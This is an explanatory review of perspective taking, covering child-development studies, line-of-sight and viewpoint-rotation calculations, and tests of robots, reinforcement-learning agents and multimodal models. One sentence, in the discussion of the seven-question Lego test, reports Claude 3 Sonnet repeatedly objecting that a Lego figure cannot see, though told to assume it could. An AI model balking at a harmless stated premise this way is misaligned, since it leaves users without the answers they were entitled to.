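# Perspective taking in artificial agents: what the ability requires and how it has been tested

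## What perspective taking is and what it asks of an agent

Perspective taking is the ability to represent what another agent sees, or how things look from where that agent is, when this may differ from one's own view. People use it when they give directions, pass tools across a table or explain a situation to someone who came in late. Developmental psychologists have studied it in children since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have also looked for it in chimpanzees and other animals. More recently, computer scientists have built it into robots, trained small networks on tasks that seem to need it, and given the psychologists' tests to general-purpose AI models.

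Ana and Ben are on opposite sides of a set of shelves that holds three jars of different sizes. Both can see the two larger jars, but a panel hides the smallest one from Ben. Ben asks Ana for "the smallest jar". Psychologists use nearly the same arrangement in the Director Task, in which a participant follows instructions from a partner who cannot see some of the objects (Meyer, Brezack and Woodward, 2024, *Neural correlates involved in perspective-taking in early childhood*).

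To hand over the right jar, Ana has to work out which jars Ben can see, a step called visibility. The panel hides the small one from him, so she can rule it out. She also has to account for the change of viewpoint. The two of them face each other, so the jar on Ana's left is on Ben's right, and a price tag lying flat on the shelf that reads 6 to her reads 9 to him. She must then remember which view is hers and which is his, which psychologists call the separation of self and other. This is harder than it sounds, because she can still see the small jar and it fits Ben's words better than any other. If she gives him that one, she makes an egocentric error, which means she acts from her own view when she should have used his.

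Suppose Ben now leaves the room and Ana moves one of the larger jars. When he comes back, she cannot work out where he expects to find it from the lines of sight at that moment. She needs to track his knowledge by keeping a record of what he saw and what he missed. Finally, she has to act on what she has worked out about his perspective, by passing a jar or telling Ben that she has moved one. Meyer and colleagues point out that even three-year-olds can find it hard to use another person's perspective when they act, especially when it conflicts with their own.

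Yin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialToM*, divide a test for AI models along similar lines, into tiers for perception, cognition and action. They write each tier as a mapping from what an observer *i* has to go on to what it should conclude about another agent *j*. Slightly simplified, the mappings are:

- perception: (Bᵢ, Hᵢ, Aⱼ) → Oⱼ
- cognition: (Bᵢ, Hᵢ, Oⱼ, Aⱼ, gⱼ) → Bᵢⱼ
- action: (Bᵢ, Bᵢⱼ, Hᵢ, gᵢ, gⱼ) → a

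Bᵢ stands for the observer's own beliefs, Hᵢ for everything it has observed so far, and Aⱼ for the other agent's actions that it has watched. The observer uses these to estimate Oⱼ, what the other agent has seen. It combines that estimate with the other's goal, gⱼ, to get Bᵢⱼ, its estimate of what the other believes. It then picks an action, a, based on both sets of beliefs and both goals. In their example, the observer has seen four books and its partner only two, and the partner asks for "the book on the table". The scheme has no separate tier for distinguishing self from other, but its notation separates them by using different symbols, Bᵢ and Bᵢⱼ. A child or a trained network can confuse the two, which is a good reason to count the separation as a step and test for it.

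### Theory of mind and empathy

Researchers in this field use some terms in several senses and call some abilities by several names. To reduce this confusion, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, asked a panel of researchers, from neuroscientists to philosophers, to develop shared definitions, and then counted how many agreed with each. No definition received unanimous agreement, though 43 of the 45 participants put their names to the result.

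The panel chose "mentalizing" as the term for the general ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others (90% agreed). Perspective taking, one form of mentalizing, is "the process by which one represents others' mental states, by adopting their perspective" (82.5% agreed). The panel wanted to reserve "theory of mind" for something narrower, the use of everyday psychological knowledge to think about minds, such as the rule of thumb that different people have different mental states. 80% agreed with this distinction, although two thirds of the experts had been using the two terms as strict synonyms.

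The term "theory of mind" is likely to keep its older, broad meaning. *At the heart of human communication*, an article on how people get from words to intended meanings, still defines it generally as the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and others. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, likewise use it for reasoning about beliefs, intentions and emotions in general. In this sense, theory of mind covers every kind of mental state, and perspective taking is the part that starts from what the other agent sees. Ana takes Ben's perspective when she works out that he can't see the small jar. If she goes on to guess that he wants a jar for his jam and would rather not ask twice, she is using theory of mind more broadly.

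Empathy differs from perspective taking. Quesque and colleagues define it as experiencing what another person feels while still telling those feelings apart from one's own (82.5%). Ana can pick the right jar without sharing Ben's impatience, or feel his impatience keenly and still hand him the wrong jar.

### Two levels, and two kinds of question

In the 1970s the psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues divided visual perspective taking into two levels. Level 1 is judging whether another person can see a given thing, and Level 2 is judging how a thing that both people can see looks from the other's position. Moll and Tomasello (2006), in *Level 1 perspective-taking at 24 months of age*, describe the difference as one between what we see and how we see it. The classic Level 1 test uses a card with a cat on one side and a dog on the other. The child looks at the cat and has to say what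 the adult opposite sees. For Level 2, the experimenter lays a picture of a turtle flat on the table, and the child has to say whether the adult sees the turtle the right way up or upside down.

Woo, Chisholm and Spelke (2024), in *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?*, illustrate the same contrast with two friends and one restaurant menu. If one friend holds the menu upright, the other sees only the back of it and has no access to the text. If the menu lies flat, both see the text, but it is upside down for one of them. The second friend can't read it comfortably in either case, but the reasons differ, and so do the calculations needed to work them out. Access is a yes-or-no matter that depends on where the person is, which way she faces, where the object is and whether anything blocks her view. Appearance can vary in many more ways. The menu may look upright,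 inverted or sideways, and it may look meaningless to somebody who does not read English, which can't be worked out from geometry.

The definition by Quesque and colleagues speaks of "adopting" a perspective, which suggests putting oneself in the other's place in imagination. Level 1 does not need that, and the panel's separate definition of Level 1 leaves the phrase out. It requires only that one determine whether something is in another person's sight. A program that draws straight lines on a floor plan would meet this definition.

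Moll and Tomasello note that, with the card showing the cat and the dog, the child and adult are looking at two different pictures on the same piece of cardboard, so there is nothing on which they have different perspectives. Moll and Tomasello prefer scenes in which some things are visible to both people and others to only one. Ana and Ben's shelves are such a scene.

The levels concern what someone sees. In *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*, Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013) distinguish this from the spatial question of where things are in relation to that person. Prunty and colleagues sort both kinds of question by level, roughly as follows.

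| | Visual question | Spatial question |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Can Ben see the tag? | Is the tag in front of Ben or behind him? |
| Level 2 | Does the tag read 6 or 9 to Ben? | Is the tag on Ben's left or his right? |

The spatial questions are not strictly about minds. Surtees and colleagues observe that a person who shuts her eyes loses her visual perspective but keeps her spatial one, and that a book can be to the front and left of a chair as well as of a person. An agent that correctly tells left from right from Ben's side has shown that it can handle the geometry, but it might do equally well with a chair in his place. Everyday requests often involve both visual and spatial perspectives. In an example from Prunty and colleagues, a speaker asks for "the jar on the left", and the listener has to rule out any jar the speaker cannot see and then work out whose left is meant.

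### When children pass

*The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking* (Moll and Kadipasaoglu, 2013) reports that children usually pass Level 1 tests between their second and third birthdays when the tests involve interacting with another person, and Level 2 tests between the ages of four and five. These ages vary considerably with what the child has to do in the test.

For Level 1, Moll and Tomasello devised a test that doesn't require the child to speak. An adult played with the child and two toys, left the room, and came back searching. One toy lay in the open and the other behind an upturned bucket, where only the child could see it. The adult looked for equally long at the open toy and at the bucket and asked where the other toy was. When 24-month-olds handed him a single toy, they chose the hidden one 67% of the time, compared with 40% in a control condition where he asked for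 a toy without searching. Children of 18 months chose it 38% of the time in both conditions. The groups had 18 children each, and the 24-month-olds still chose the visible toy about a third of the time, so two years is about when children begin to show the ability in their behavior.

Looking times provide evidence of Level 1 perspective taking at an earlier age. Infants and toddlers tend to look longer at events they did not expect. Using this measure, Woo and colleagues found that toddlers of 14 to 15 months expected an actor's reaching to depend on what he could see, even when their own view was different. In seven further experiments with 206 toddlers, the researchers varied how pictures looked to the actor, for instance by showing a face that was upright for him and upside down for the child. They found no sign that the toddlers took this into account. Looking longer is weaker evidence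 than handing someone a toy. Still, the gap between the levels appeared at one age and with one method, which makes it harder to attribute to the wording of the older Level 2 questions.

The wording of the question does matter, though. In *How Does It Look?*, Moll and Meltzoff (2011) tested 24 children aged 36 months using colour filters instead of asking whether something looked upside down. Each child had two identical white objects in front of her, and an adult saw one of them through a blue filter. When the adult asked for the blue one, the children picked the right object 87% of the time, more than a year earlier than children usually pass such tests. In *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare this with a later filter study. Three-year-olds in that study were right on 71% of trials when they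 only had to choose an object, but on 44% when they had to state and compare what they and the adult each saw. Children aged four and a half scored 79% and 74% respectively. In a separate chapter, Moll and Meltzoff (2011) treat explicitly understanding two views of the same thing as a separate stage, "level 2B", which they say children reach at about four and a half.

Level 2 perspective taking continues to develop after age five. *Picturing perspectives* reports that children made many errors up to the age of nine or ten in Piaget and Inhelder's three mountains task, where they had to pick out another observer's view of a model landscape. Ding and colleagues cite a simpler test with photographs in which four-year-olds averaged 35% correct and eight-year-olds 76%. The usual figure of four to five years fits questions about a single object with two possible answers, such as the turtle question.

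### Egocentric and allocentric coding

An agent also needs a way to record where things are. Egocentric coding records positions relative to the agent's own body, and allocentric coding records them relative to something outside it, such as a fixed map. *The Role of Temporal Order in Egocentric and Allocentric Spatial Representations* gives the example of a cup that may be one metre away from me (egocentric) or one metre away from the book (allocentric).

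In egocentric coding, an object's coordinates change when the agent moves or turns, even if the object stays still. For example, if an agent is at column 2, row 2 of a grid, facing north, and a piece of food is at column 4, row 6, the food is four squares ahead and two to the right. When the agent turns east, the food is two squares ahead and four to the left. In allocentric coding, the food stays at (4, 6). Suppose a second agent is at (4, 9), facing south. Subtracting its position from the food's gives (0, −3), which is three squares straight ahead for an agent facing south. An agent with allocentric coding can therefore work out another agent's view with the same calculation it uses for its own, substituting the other's position and heading. An agent with egocentric coding must first convert that position and heading out of its own frame.

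Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) suspected that allocentric coding might make perspective taking easier to learn, and they tested this in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Egocentric coding records everything relative to the agent's own body, whereas the egocentric error is answering from one's own perspective when asked about someone else's. An agent can avoid this error while using egocentric coding, and can make it even with a perfect allocentric map.

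### The artificial agents

Researchers have tested three different kinds of machine. Some are robots with hand-written perspective modules. Fischer (2021), in *Bio-inspired Robot Perception Coupled With Robot-modeled Human Perception*, describes the iCub, a humanoid robot with a depth camera mounted above it. For Level 1, its software traces lines of sight to find objects that only one party can see. For Level 2, it mentally rotates the scene to the other party's viewpoint. Earlier robots of this type include Coyote, which *Perspective-corrected Spatial Referring Expression Generation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) lists as performing Level 1. Engineers test such a robot by placing it among people and objects and checking whether it works out what a person can see, or which object an ambiguous request refers to.

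Small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes their actions, start with no such modules. Labash and colleagues let one control a figure in a grid world and gave it maps of ones and zeros that marked where everything was. Researchers test these networks by making the reward for an action depend on what another agent can see. In competitive feeding, for example, a subordinate animal should take only food that its dominant rival does not see or know about. Researchers then measure how well the network's choices follow that rule.

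Multimodal models are general-purpose language models that also take images or video as input. Researchers usually test them by showing them a picture or clip, asking a question about it and marking the answer. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a monkey and a card, and the model has to say what the monkey sees on the card. Yin and colleagues wrote 1,172 questions about scenes in a simulated household. Prunty and colleagues prefer pictures to the short stories of older theory-of-mind tests, because the models' training data includes many similar stories and models can often score well on them through shallow associations. They also ask control questions, such as which wall the person in the picture is facing, because a model that misreads the picture will fail for reasons that have little to do with perspective.

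When the iCub answers correctly, we know that a line-of-sight calculation is behind the answer because an engineer programmed it. A trained network or a multimodal model may reach the same answer through a behaviour rule, a learned link between cues and outcomes that doesn't represent what the other agent sees. Prunty and colleagues mention a plausible rule, which is to swap left and right if the figure faces the viewer. This rule works for Ana and Ben but does not cover a third person standing at the end of the shelves.

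## Working out what another agent can see

The panel makes it easy for Ana to tell which jars Ben can see. In other scenes, Level 1 perspective taking may need a short three-part calculation.

### The line-of-sight calculation

1. Find the other agent's position and the direction it is facing.
2. Draw a line from the agent to the object, and measure the angle between this line and the facing direction. The object lies in the agent's field of view if the angle is at most half the width of the field.
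3. Check whether anything opaque crosses the line between the agent and the object.

The agent can see the object only if the object passes both checks. Zhou and Kong (2026), in *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion*, write the angle check as |α| ≤ Φ/2, where α is the angle between the agent's facing direction and the line to the object, and Φ is the full field of view, for example 120 degrees. The limit is Φ/2 because the field extends equally far to the left and right of the facing direction. In their version, the object is the observer itself, which needs to know whether the other agent can see it.

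With coordinates, the angle comes from a standard formula:

cos α = (f · d) / (|f| |d|)

In this formula, f is an arrow pointing the way the agent faces, and d is an arrow from the agent to the object. If a figure stands at (3, 2) on a floor plan and faces west with a 120-degree field of view, then f is (−1, 0) and the angle between f and d can be at most 60 degrees.

- A cup is at (1, 3). The arrow d is (−2, 1), so cos α = 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 and α is about 27 degrees. The cup is in the field of view.
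- A lamp is at (2, 5). The arrow d is (−1, 3), so cos α = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32 and α is about 72 degrees. The figure can't see the lamp.

Adding a wall from (2, 2) to (2, 3) hides the cup from the figure, because the line between them crosses the wall at (2, 2.5). A ball at (1, 1) is also 27 degrees off the facing direction, but on the other side. The line to the ball passes through (2, 1.5) and misses the wall, so the figure can still see the ball. A wall behind the cup would not hide it, because the wall would not cross the line between the figure and the cup.

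The result depends on the chosen field of view and on how the program handles walls. With a field of view of 180 degrees instead of 120, the lamp would count as visible. A floor plan leaves out height, so a program that uses one would treat a low wall as blocking the view of someone tall enough to look over it. Zhou and Kong's formula accounts only for the angle, so a wall between the two agents would not change its result.

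The second and third parts are simple arithmetic for a machine that already has the coordinates, such as a program with a map of the room. An agent that has only a picture must first estimate where the other agent is and which way it faces, and an error in either estimate carries through to the answer. If an observer misreads the figure as facing south-west, she calculates an angle of 72 degrees to the cup and concludes that the cup is out of view. If she misreads the figure as facing north-west, she calculates an angle of 27 degrees to the lamp and concludes that the lamp is visible.

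### Children and adults

Infants already take some of these conditions into account. According to the research that Moll and Tomasello review, one-year-olds can tell precisely what another person is looking at. At 12 to 15 months they show some understanding that a screen blocks an adult's view unless it is transparent or has a window, and that an adult with closed eyes or a blindfold can't see. Moll and Tomasello do not count this as Level 1 perspective taking, because they think that understanding a perspective also means working out what the other person sees from it. The infants in those studies only had to try to look at what the adult was already looking at.

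Hiding an object is a harder test, because the child has to arrange things so that the other person can't see it. Lempers, Flavell and Flavell (1977) and Flavell, Shipstead and Croft (1978) studied this in young children. According to Melis's (2010) summary of their results, children aged 30 to 36 months can hide an object from someone by moving it behind a screen when an adult tells them to hide it.

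Two-and-a-half-year-olds fail, however, if they have to leave the object where it is and put the screen in front of it. McGuigan and Doherty (2002), in *The relation between hiding skill and judgement of eye direction*, replicated this result, and the children made almost no mistakes when they could move the object. Their success at moving the screen correlated with their success at saying what a person in a picture was looking at (0.54 after adjusting for age and performance on a control task).

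Both ways of hiding end with the screen between the object and the other person's eyes. A child might move the object behind the screen knowing only that things behind screens are out of sight. To place the screen correctly, she needs some idea of where the other person's line of sight runs. The correlation fits this explanation but can't prove it. According to Melis, children can hide things in both ways by the age of three. They still have trouble with how things look to another person. Moll, Meltzoff and colleagues (2012) report that in Flavell's 1981 studies, three-year-olds did no better on the turtle question when the experimenter asked whether the turtle was "standing on its head".

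A child can also fail a visibility test for reasons unrelated to visibility. Before their study with the searching adult, Moll and Tomasello tried a simpler design. They put two toys in boxes open towards the child, one transparent and one black, so that an adult on the far side could see only one toy. The adult exclaimed "Oh great, look!" and asked the child to hand it over. The children tended to take the toy on the right, and when the researchers stacked the boxes, the children still didn't reliably choose the toy the adult could see. Moll and Tomasello suspected that the request had confused the children, since an adult who wanted the visible toy could have pointed at it. When the researchers changed the request and placed the toys further apart, two-year-olds succeeded.

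Adults quickly judge whether another person can see something, and they take no longer when that person faces a very different way from themselves. Prunty and colleagues contrast these judgements, which people make by following a line of sight, with judgements of how something looks to another person. The latter slow down as the angle between the two people's facing directions, called the angular disparity, grows. The contrast makes sense if adults do something like the calculation above, because tracing a line from Ben to a jar takes the same steps whether Ben stands beside Ana or opposite her.

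### Depth and line of sight in neural networks

Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *The 3D-PC*, tested whether neural networks learn this ability from training on ordinary images. They built realistic three-dimensional scenes from videos of everyday objects and placed a green camera and a red ball in each. They asked two questions about the same pictures. The first, whether the camera was closer to the viewer than the ball, tests depth perception. The second was whether the camera could "see" the ball. The researchers balanced the correct answers so that a network couldn't use the answer to one question to guess the other.

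The researchers tested 327 networks. For most of these they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the network's internal activity. People found the line-of-sight question easier than the depth question, with 87% correct compared with 75%, while the networks did better on depth. Fifteen of the networks were about as accurate as people on depth, and three were better. On line of sight, the best network scored 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The chatbots they tested, versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from that time, scored between 50% and 52%.

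So these networks had learned a good deal about the layout of a scene without learning what is visible from another point in it. Linsley and colleagues then trained the networks directly on the line-of-sight question, and four reached human accuracy. To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers made new pictures in which the viewer's position stayed fixed while the green camera and the ball moved across the scene, so that an object in the middle came between them for a while. People scored 87% on these pictures, while the best retrained network scored 66%.

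An agent that traced the line between the camera and the ball would have no special difficulty with the new pictures. Linsley and colleagues also checked which parts of a picture influenced the networks' answers, and found that the camera and the ball did. They conclude that the networks were using the size and position of the two objects as cues, a behaviour rule that works for one set of pictures and fails on another, but they could not say exactly what the rule was. The human score on the second set is rough, because only three people took that test. Still, 66% is a large drop for networks that had come close to human accuracy on the first set.

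### Recognizing an object and knowing who sees it

Unlike the green camera, which has no face or eyes, the agents in *Seeing Through Their Eyes* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2024) were people and Lego figures. The study tested 12 multimodal models from 2024 on photographs of them. A typical question in the Isle-Bricks set was whether the Lego figure with brown hair could see the cat. In Isle-Dots, a man in a purple hoodie stood in a room with coloured shapes on the walls, and the model had to say how many red dots the man could see. The two sets contained 230 pictures in total.

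Each question came with a control question about the same picture, such as whether there was a cat in it or how many red dots it contained. The models answered 83% of the control questions correctly, but only about 54% of the questions about what the figure or man could see, which was little better than guessing between the two possible answers. A model's score on the control questions was barely correlated with its score on the perspective questions (0.10). When the researchers told the models to analyze the picture step by step first, the average score on the perspective questions rose by 13%, but some models did not improve and a few got worse.

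The control questions show that the models could usually find the cat, but not whether they went wrong on the figure's direction, on the obstacles or on combining the two. In the later *Beyond Recognition*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by asking seven questions about every picture. They photographed one Lego figure and one object in 144 arrangements, from above and from the side, with the figure facing towards the object or away from it. Three questions were about recognition, such as how many objects there were. Two were about spatial reasoning: the compass direction of the object from the figure, and the direction the figure was facing. The last two were about perspective: whether the figure saw the object, and whether the object was in front of the figure, behind it, or to its left or right.

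Most of the models did well on recognition. The table gives some of their scores on the three questions most relevant to visibility.

| Model | Direction of the object | Direction the figure faces | Does the figure see the object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6% | 72.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 95.8% | 64.6% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9% | 55.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.2% | 46.5% | 54.2% |
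| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.3% | 41.7% | 48.6% |

The figure saw the object in exactly half of the pictures, so a model that guessed would score 50% in the last column. Only GPT-4o did much better than that. It scored higher for visibility than for facing direction, but the visibility question is easier to guess because it has two possible answers instead of four. Claude 3 Sonnet got 38.9% on visibility, partly because it often objected that a Lego figure can't see anything, even though it had been told to assume that the figure could.

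These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would score. They still show which part of the calculation can fail. The models nearly always located the object correctly, but they were much worse at working out which way the figure was facing.

### Reading which way someone is facing

Several of the models in the seven-question test tended to give one particular answer when asked which direction the figure faced. For GPT-4 Turbo it was "east". Góral and colleagues tried to correct this bias by changing the pictures. When they removed the object and showed the figure alone, the model answered "east" for 31 of 36 pictures. Enlarging the figure had no real effect. When they wrote N, E, S and W on the pictures, the model still answered "east" for 27 of 36. When they replaced the figure with a real person, it answered "east" for all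 eight photographs.

If this were the only problem, a model should do well once it is given the facing direction. Góral and colleagues tested this by adding the correct direction to the visibility question. The scenes had no obstacles, so if the object is to the west and the figure faces west, the figure sees it. The models could already usually tell where the object was, yet their visibility scores barely rose. They seem not to have combined the two directions, even when they had both. The researchers limited answers to 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which left little room for working through the steps, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length before they answer.

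Models have also had trouble with facing direction in other tests. For the Rotating Figure Task, which shows a person from above, Prunty and colleagues had to add an arrow to their pictures because the models could not identify where the person was looking. Even with the arrow, OpenAI's o4-mini was right about visibility 98% to 99% of the time when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer or nearly the opposite way, but only 81% to 83% of the time at angles in between. A program that traced lines of sight would not lose accuracy at those angles.

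Video does not necessarily make the facing direction easier to read. Zhou and Kong used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract information from video recorded by one agent, including how a second agent was oriented relative to the camera. It got the orientation right about 60% of the time, and about 51% when they added sound. They passed this information to another language model, which had to infer where the second agent would think the first one was. They had written the angle check into that model's instructions, but the check can't correct a wrong facing direction.

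### Several agents in one scene

When there are two people in a room, an observer has to work out what the right one can see. Góral and colleagues varied the number of figures and obstacles in Isle-Bricks, and the effect was clearest for GPT-4o. It answered 80% of the questions correctly when the picture held one figure and one object, 71% when the researchers added a wardrobe that sometimes blocked the view, and 37% when they added a second figure as well.

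The 12 models averaged 51%, 53% and 39%. The wardrobe made little difference to the average because most of the models were already guessing. But the second figure lowered it to below chance, which suggests a systematic error. Góral and colleagues think the models may not have known whose perspective to take. Answering for the wrong figure would produce scores below 50% if the two figures usually saw different things. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers divided just over a hundred pictures into six groups, so each score rests on only a few pictures.

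### Barriers

Newer models have done much better with barriers, at least in simple scenes. In August 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a version of the Director Task (*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*). The director stood on the far side of a table of coloured blocks, and a partition hid one block from him. Asked which blocks he could see, the models listed them correctly 71% of the time on average. The test had only twelve scenes.

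Two months later, *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reported results for a similar task with 160 scenes. Each scene had three or four numbered blocks, and the partition again hid only one. The researchers showed each scene to a model five times and counted an answer as correct only if it listed exactly the blocks the director could see. Six GPT models were correct 88% to 97% of the time. Of the two models that outsiders can download, Qwen3.8-27B was correct 95.5% of the time and Muse Glimmer-30B 65%.

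It is hard to say why these scores are higher than those of Zhang and colleagues. The models, scenes, block labels and wording were all partly different. Guo and colleagues also told the models the rule they needed, that the director can see a block only when nothing stands between it and his eyes. Their scenes had only one director, who always faced the model, and they discarded any scene in which the partition covered part of a block. The high scores therefore show how well the models did the third part of the calculation when the first two were very easy.

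A mistake about what the director can see can lead a model to choose the wrong object. Guo and colleagues also had the director say "move the largest block" when the largest block was behind the partition, where the director couldn't see it. Muse Glimmer-30B chose that block in 163 of 800 replies, and in 160 of those it had concluded in its written reasoning that the director could see the block. Several of the GPT models chose the hidden block much more often, even though they had usually reported correctly that the director couldn't see it, so their errors must have arisen at a later step.

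One of the GPT models, GPT-6 Luna, was also sensitive to wording that would not affect a line-of-sight calculation. In one version of the prompt, Guo and colleagues added a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the blocks he can't see, and that his words refer only to blocks he can see. The added sentence didn't change which blocks were behind the partition, but the model's correct lists fell from 741 to 668 out of 800.

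## Working out how a scene looks from another position

When Ben asks Ana for "the jar on the left", she can't work out which of the two larger jars he means from his lines of sight alone. Level 2 questions like this one need a further calculation.

### The change-of-viewpoint calculation

1. Subtract the other agent's position from the object's position, which gives the same arrow d as in the line-of-sight calculation.
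2. Rotate this arrow into the agent's facing direction, so that north and east on the floor plan become "ahead" and "right" for that agent.

Write d as (x, y) and the facing direction f as (u, v), with f one unit long. The rotation is then:

ahead = xu + yv

right = xv − yu

A negative "ahead" value means the object is behind the agent, and a negative "right" value means it is on the agent's left.

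This example uses the earlier floor plan without its wall. The figure at (3, 2) faces west, so its f is (−1, 0). A new observer at (0, 0) faces north, so her f is (0, 1). The arrow from the figure to the ball at (1, 1) is (−2, −1), which gives ahead = (−2)(−1) + (−1)(0) = 2 and right = (−2)(0) − (−1)(−1) = −1. The ball is two squares ahead of the figure and one to its left.

| Object | From the observer | From the figure |
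|---|---|---|
| Cup at (1, 3) | 3 ahead, 1 to the right | 2 ahead, 1 to the right |
| Ball at (1, 1) | 1 ahead, 1 to the right | 2 ahead, 1 to the left |

The cup and the ball are both on the observer's right. For the figure, who is a quarter turn from her, the cup is on the right and the ball is on the left. If the observer swaps her left and right to get the figure's view, she is wrong about the cup, and if she keeps them, she is wrong about the ball. No rule that uses only her left and right can give both answers, because the objects differ for her only in how far ahead they are. The quarter turn makes that difference in distance a difference between left and right for the figure.

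Swapping left and right works when two people stand directly opposite and face each other. If the figure stood at (0, 5) and faced south, everything on the observer's right would be on its left. The swap can fail when they face in opposite directions but one stands further to the side. A figure at (3, 5) that faces south has the cup two squares to its right, and the cup is also on the observer's right, because it lies between them. The swap is safer when the question compares two objects, since people who face in opposite directions always see them in the opposite left-to-right order. It therefore works for Ana when Ben asks for the jar on the left.

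The direction a person faces also determines how a flat symbol looks to them. A digit on the floor is upright for them if its top points the way they are facing. Suppose a 6 lies with its top pointing west. The figure facing west reads 6, a figure facing east would read 9, and the observer facing north sees the digit lying on its side. She has to know which way the figure faces to tell whether it sees a 6 or a 9, because turning her own view upside down would still leave the digit on its side.

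### The three mountains task

Piaget and Inhelder tested whether children could work out how a model landscape looked from another position. The model had three mountains of different sizes, one topped with snow, one with a red cross and one with a hut. The child looked at it from all sides and then sat in front of it. The experimenter placed a doll at another position, and the child had to pick the photograph that showed the doll's view. According to *Picturing perspectives*, children who chose wrongly often picked their own view, and Piaget and Inhelder took this to mean that young children cannot coordinate several perspectives.

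Critics have objected that the task is hard for other reasons. The child has to apply the calculation to three mountains, work out which ones partly hide the others, and compare the result with a set of photographs. In 1975 Martin Hughes tried a more familiar situation, in which children had to hide a boy doll behind crossing walls so that two policeman dolls couldn't see it. About 90% of children between three and a half and five managed it. In the same year, Helen Borke replaced the mountains with a farm containing a lake, animals and a building, and had the Sesame Street character Grover drive around it. Even three-year-olds did well at working out what Grover saw.

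We can learn little from Hughes's result about the change of viewpoint, because a child can hide a doll using lines of sight alone. Borke's result is more relevant, since the children in her study had to work out how a scene looked from elsewhere. It suggests that the unfamiliar mountains and the method of answering caused some of the errors at later ages. *Perspective-Taking*, a 2020 article, criticizes researchers for being unclear about which mental process they are studying. Its examples are variants of the task in which the child turns away from the model or the experimenter covers it. In these variants the child also has to remember the scene, so a wrong answer could be a failure of memory.

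### How adults change viewpoint

Adults seldom get simple Level 2 questions wrong, so psychologists measure how long they take to answer. *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (Leonard, Woodard and Murray, 2024) summarizes a 2013 experiment by Surtees, Apperly and Samson in which participants saw a figure with a number or a block nearby. When participants had to say whether the number was a 6 or a 9 for the figure, or whether the block was on its left or right, they took longer as the angle between their viewpoint and the figure's increased. They did not take longer at larger angles when they only had to judge whether the figure could see the object.

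*Monkey Do, Monkey See?*, a 2025 study of adults, measured how response time varied with the direction another person faced. Participants took about 630 milliseconds when they and the person they judged faced the same way, about 100 milliseconds longer when that person was rotated a quarter turn to the left or right, and 283 milliseconds longer when the two were face to face.

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found a similar pattern for objects in 1971. The time people needed to decide whether two pictures showed the same object grew steadily with the angle between them, as if people were turning one of the objects in their minds. Prunty and colleagues also describe Level 2 judgements as involving mental rotation, citing Pascale Michelon and Jeffrey Zacks's 2006 paper *Two kinds of visual perspective taking* among other evidence.

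People could do this by mentally turning the scene, as Shepard and Metzler's participants turned objects, or by imagining themselves turning until they face the same way as the other person. Both would take longer at larger angles. Posture helps to decide between them, because it should make little difference if a person is only turning a scene in her head. In their paper on embodied self-rotation, Surtees and colleagues found that the difficulty of both the numeral and the left-right judgements also depended on the position of the participant's own body. *Spatial–numerical associations in the presence of an avatar* describes a similar result from Kessler and Thomson, whose participants answered faster when their bodies were already turned in the direction of the change. Both findings favour the idea that people imagine moving themselves.

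The formula takes the same few multiplications and additions whether the angle is 10 degrees or 170, with no gradual turning. The response times are therefore evidence about how people solve the problem, and an artificial agent could solve it without anything like mental rotation. The agent's accuracy at different angles is still informative, because an agent that did the calculation correctly would not fail at particular angles.

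### Early tests of multimodal models

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, adapted the three mountains task for multimodal models. They replaced the mountains with groups of three or four cans and placed a doll facing the cans from different sides. None of the 37 models beat the score expected from guessing, about 29%, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones. The models scored well below chance. Gao and colleagues argue that models unable to read the pictures would have scored near chance, and conclude that these models were describing their own view rather than the doll's. But a single overall score doesn't show at which angles the models went wrong.

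Leonard and colleagues gave GPT-4o pictures of a figure with a cube, taken from eight angles. The model was almost perfect at six of the eight angles when asked whether the cube was in front of the figure or behind it. When asked whether the cube was on the figure's left or right, or which character the figure would see on it, the model began to fail when the figure's viewpoint differed from the camera's by about 90 degrees.

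The researchers then told the model to work through the left-right question step by step. This helped a great deal at 180 degrees but not between 90 and 180. They concluded that language lacks the precision this kind of spatial thinking requires. A simpler explanation is that their instructions gave no rule for a person facing sideways. They told the model only to reverse left and right if the person faced the camera and to keep them if the person faced away. The formula for sideways cases can also be put into words, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of language.

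### The Rotating Figure Task

Prunty and colleagues ran a much larger version of this experiment in March 2026. In their Rotating Figure Task, the person seen from above stands in a room with coloured walls and a symbol, such as a 6 or a 9, on the floor. The person can face any direction, so the angular disparity ranges from 0 to 180 degrees.

There are three tests:

- Test 1 asks whether the person can see the symbol, or whether it is in front of the person or behind.
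- Test 2 asks which number or letter the person sees, or whether it is on the person's left or right.
- Test 3 puts two symbols on the floor and asks what the person sees on one side, for example the left. The model has to work out both which symbol the question means and how it looks to the person.

Two sets of control questions cover what the symbol is from the viewer's own position and which way the person is facing. The researchers generated 3,000 pictures for each of the three tests and two control sets. Everything except Test 3 had two kinds of question, for a total of 27,000 trials. The researchers ran all the trials on four OpenAI models: GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which answer without extended reasoning, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason before they answer.

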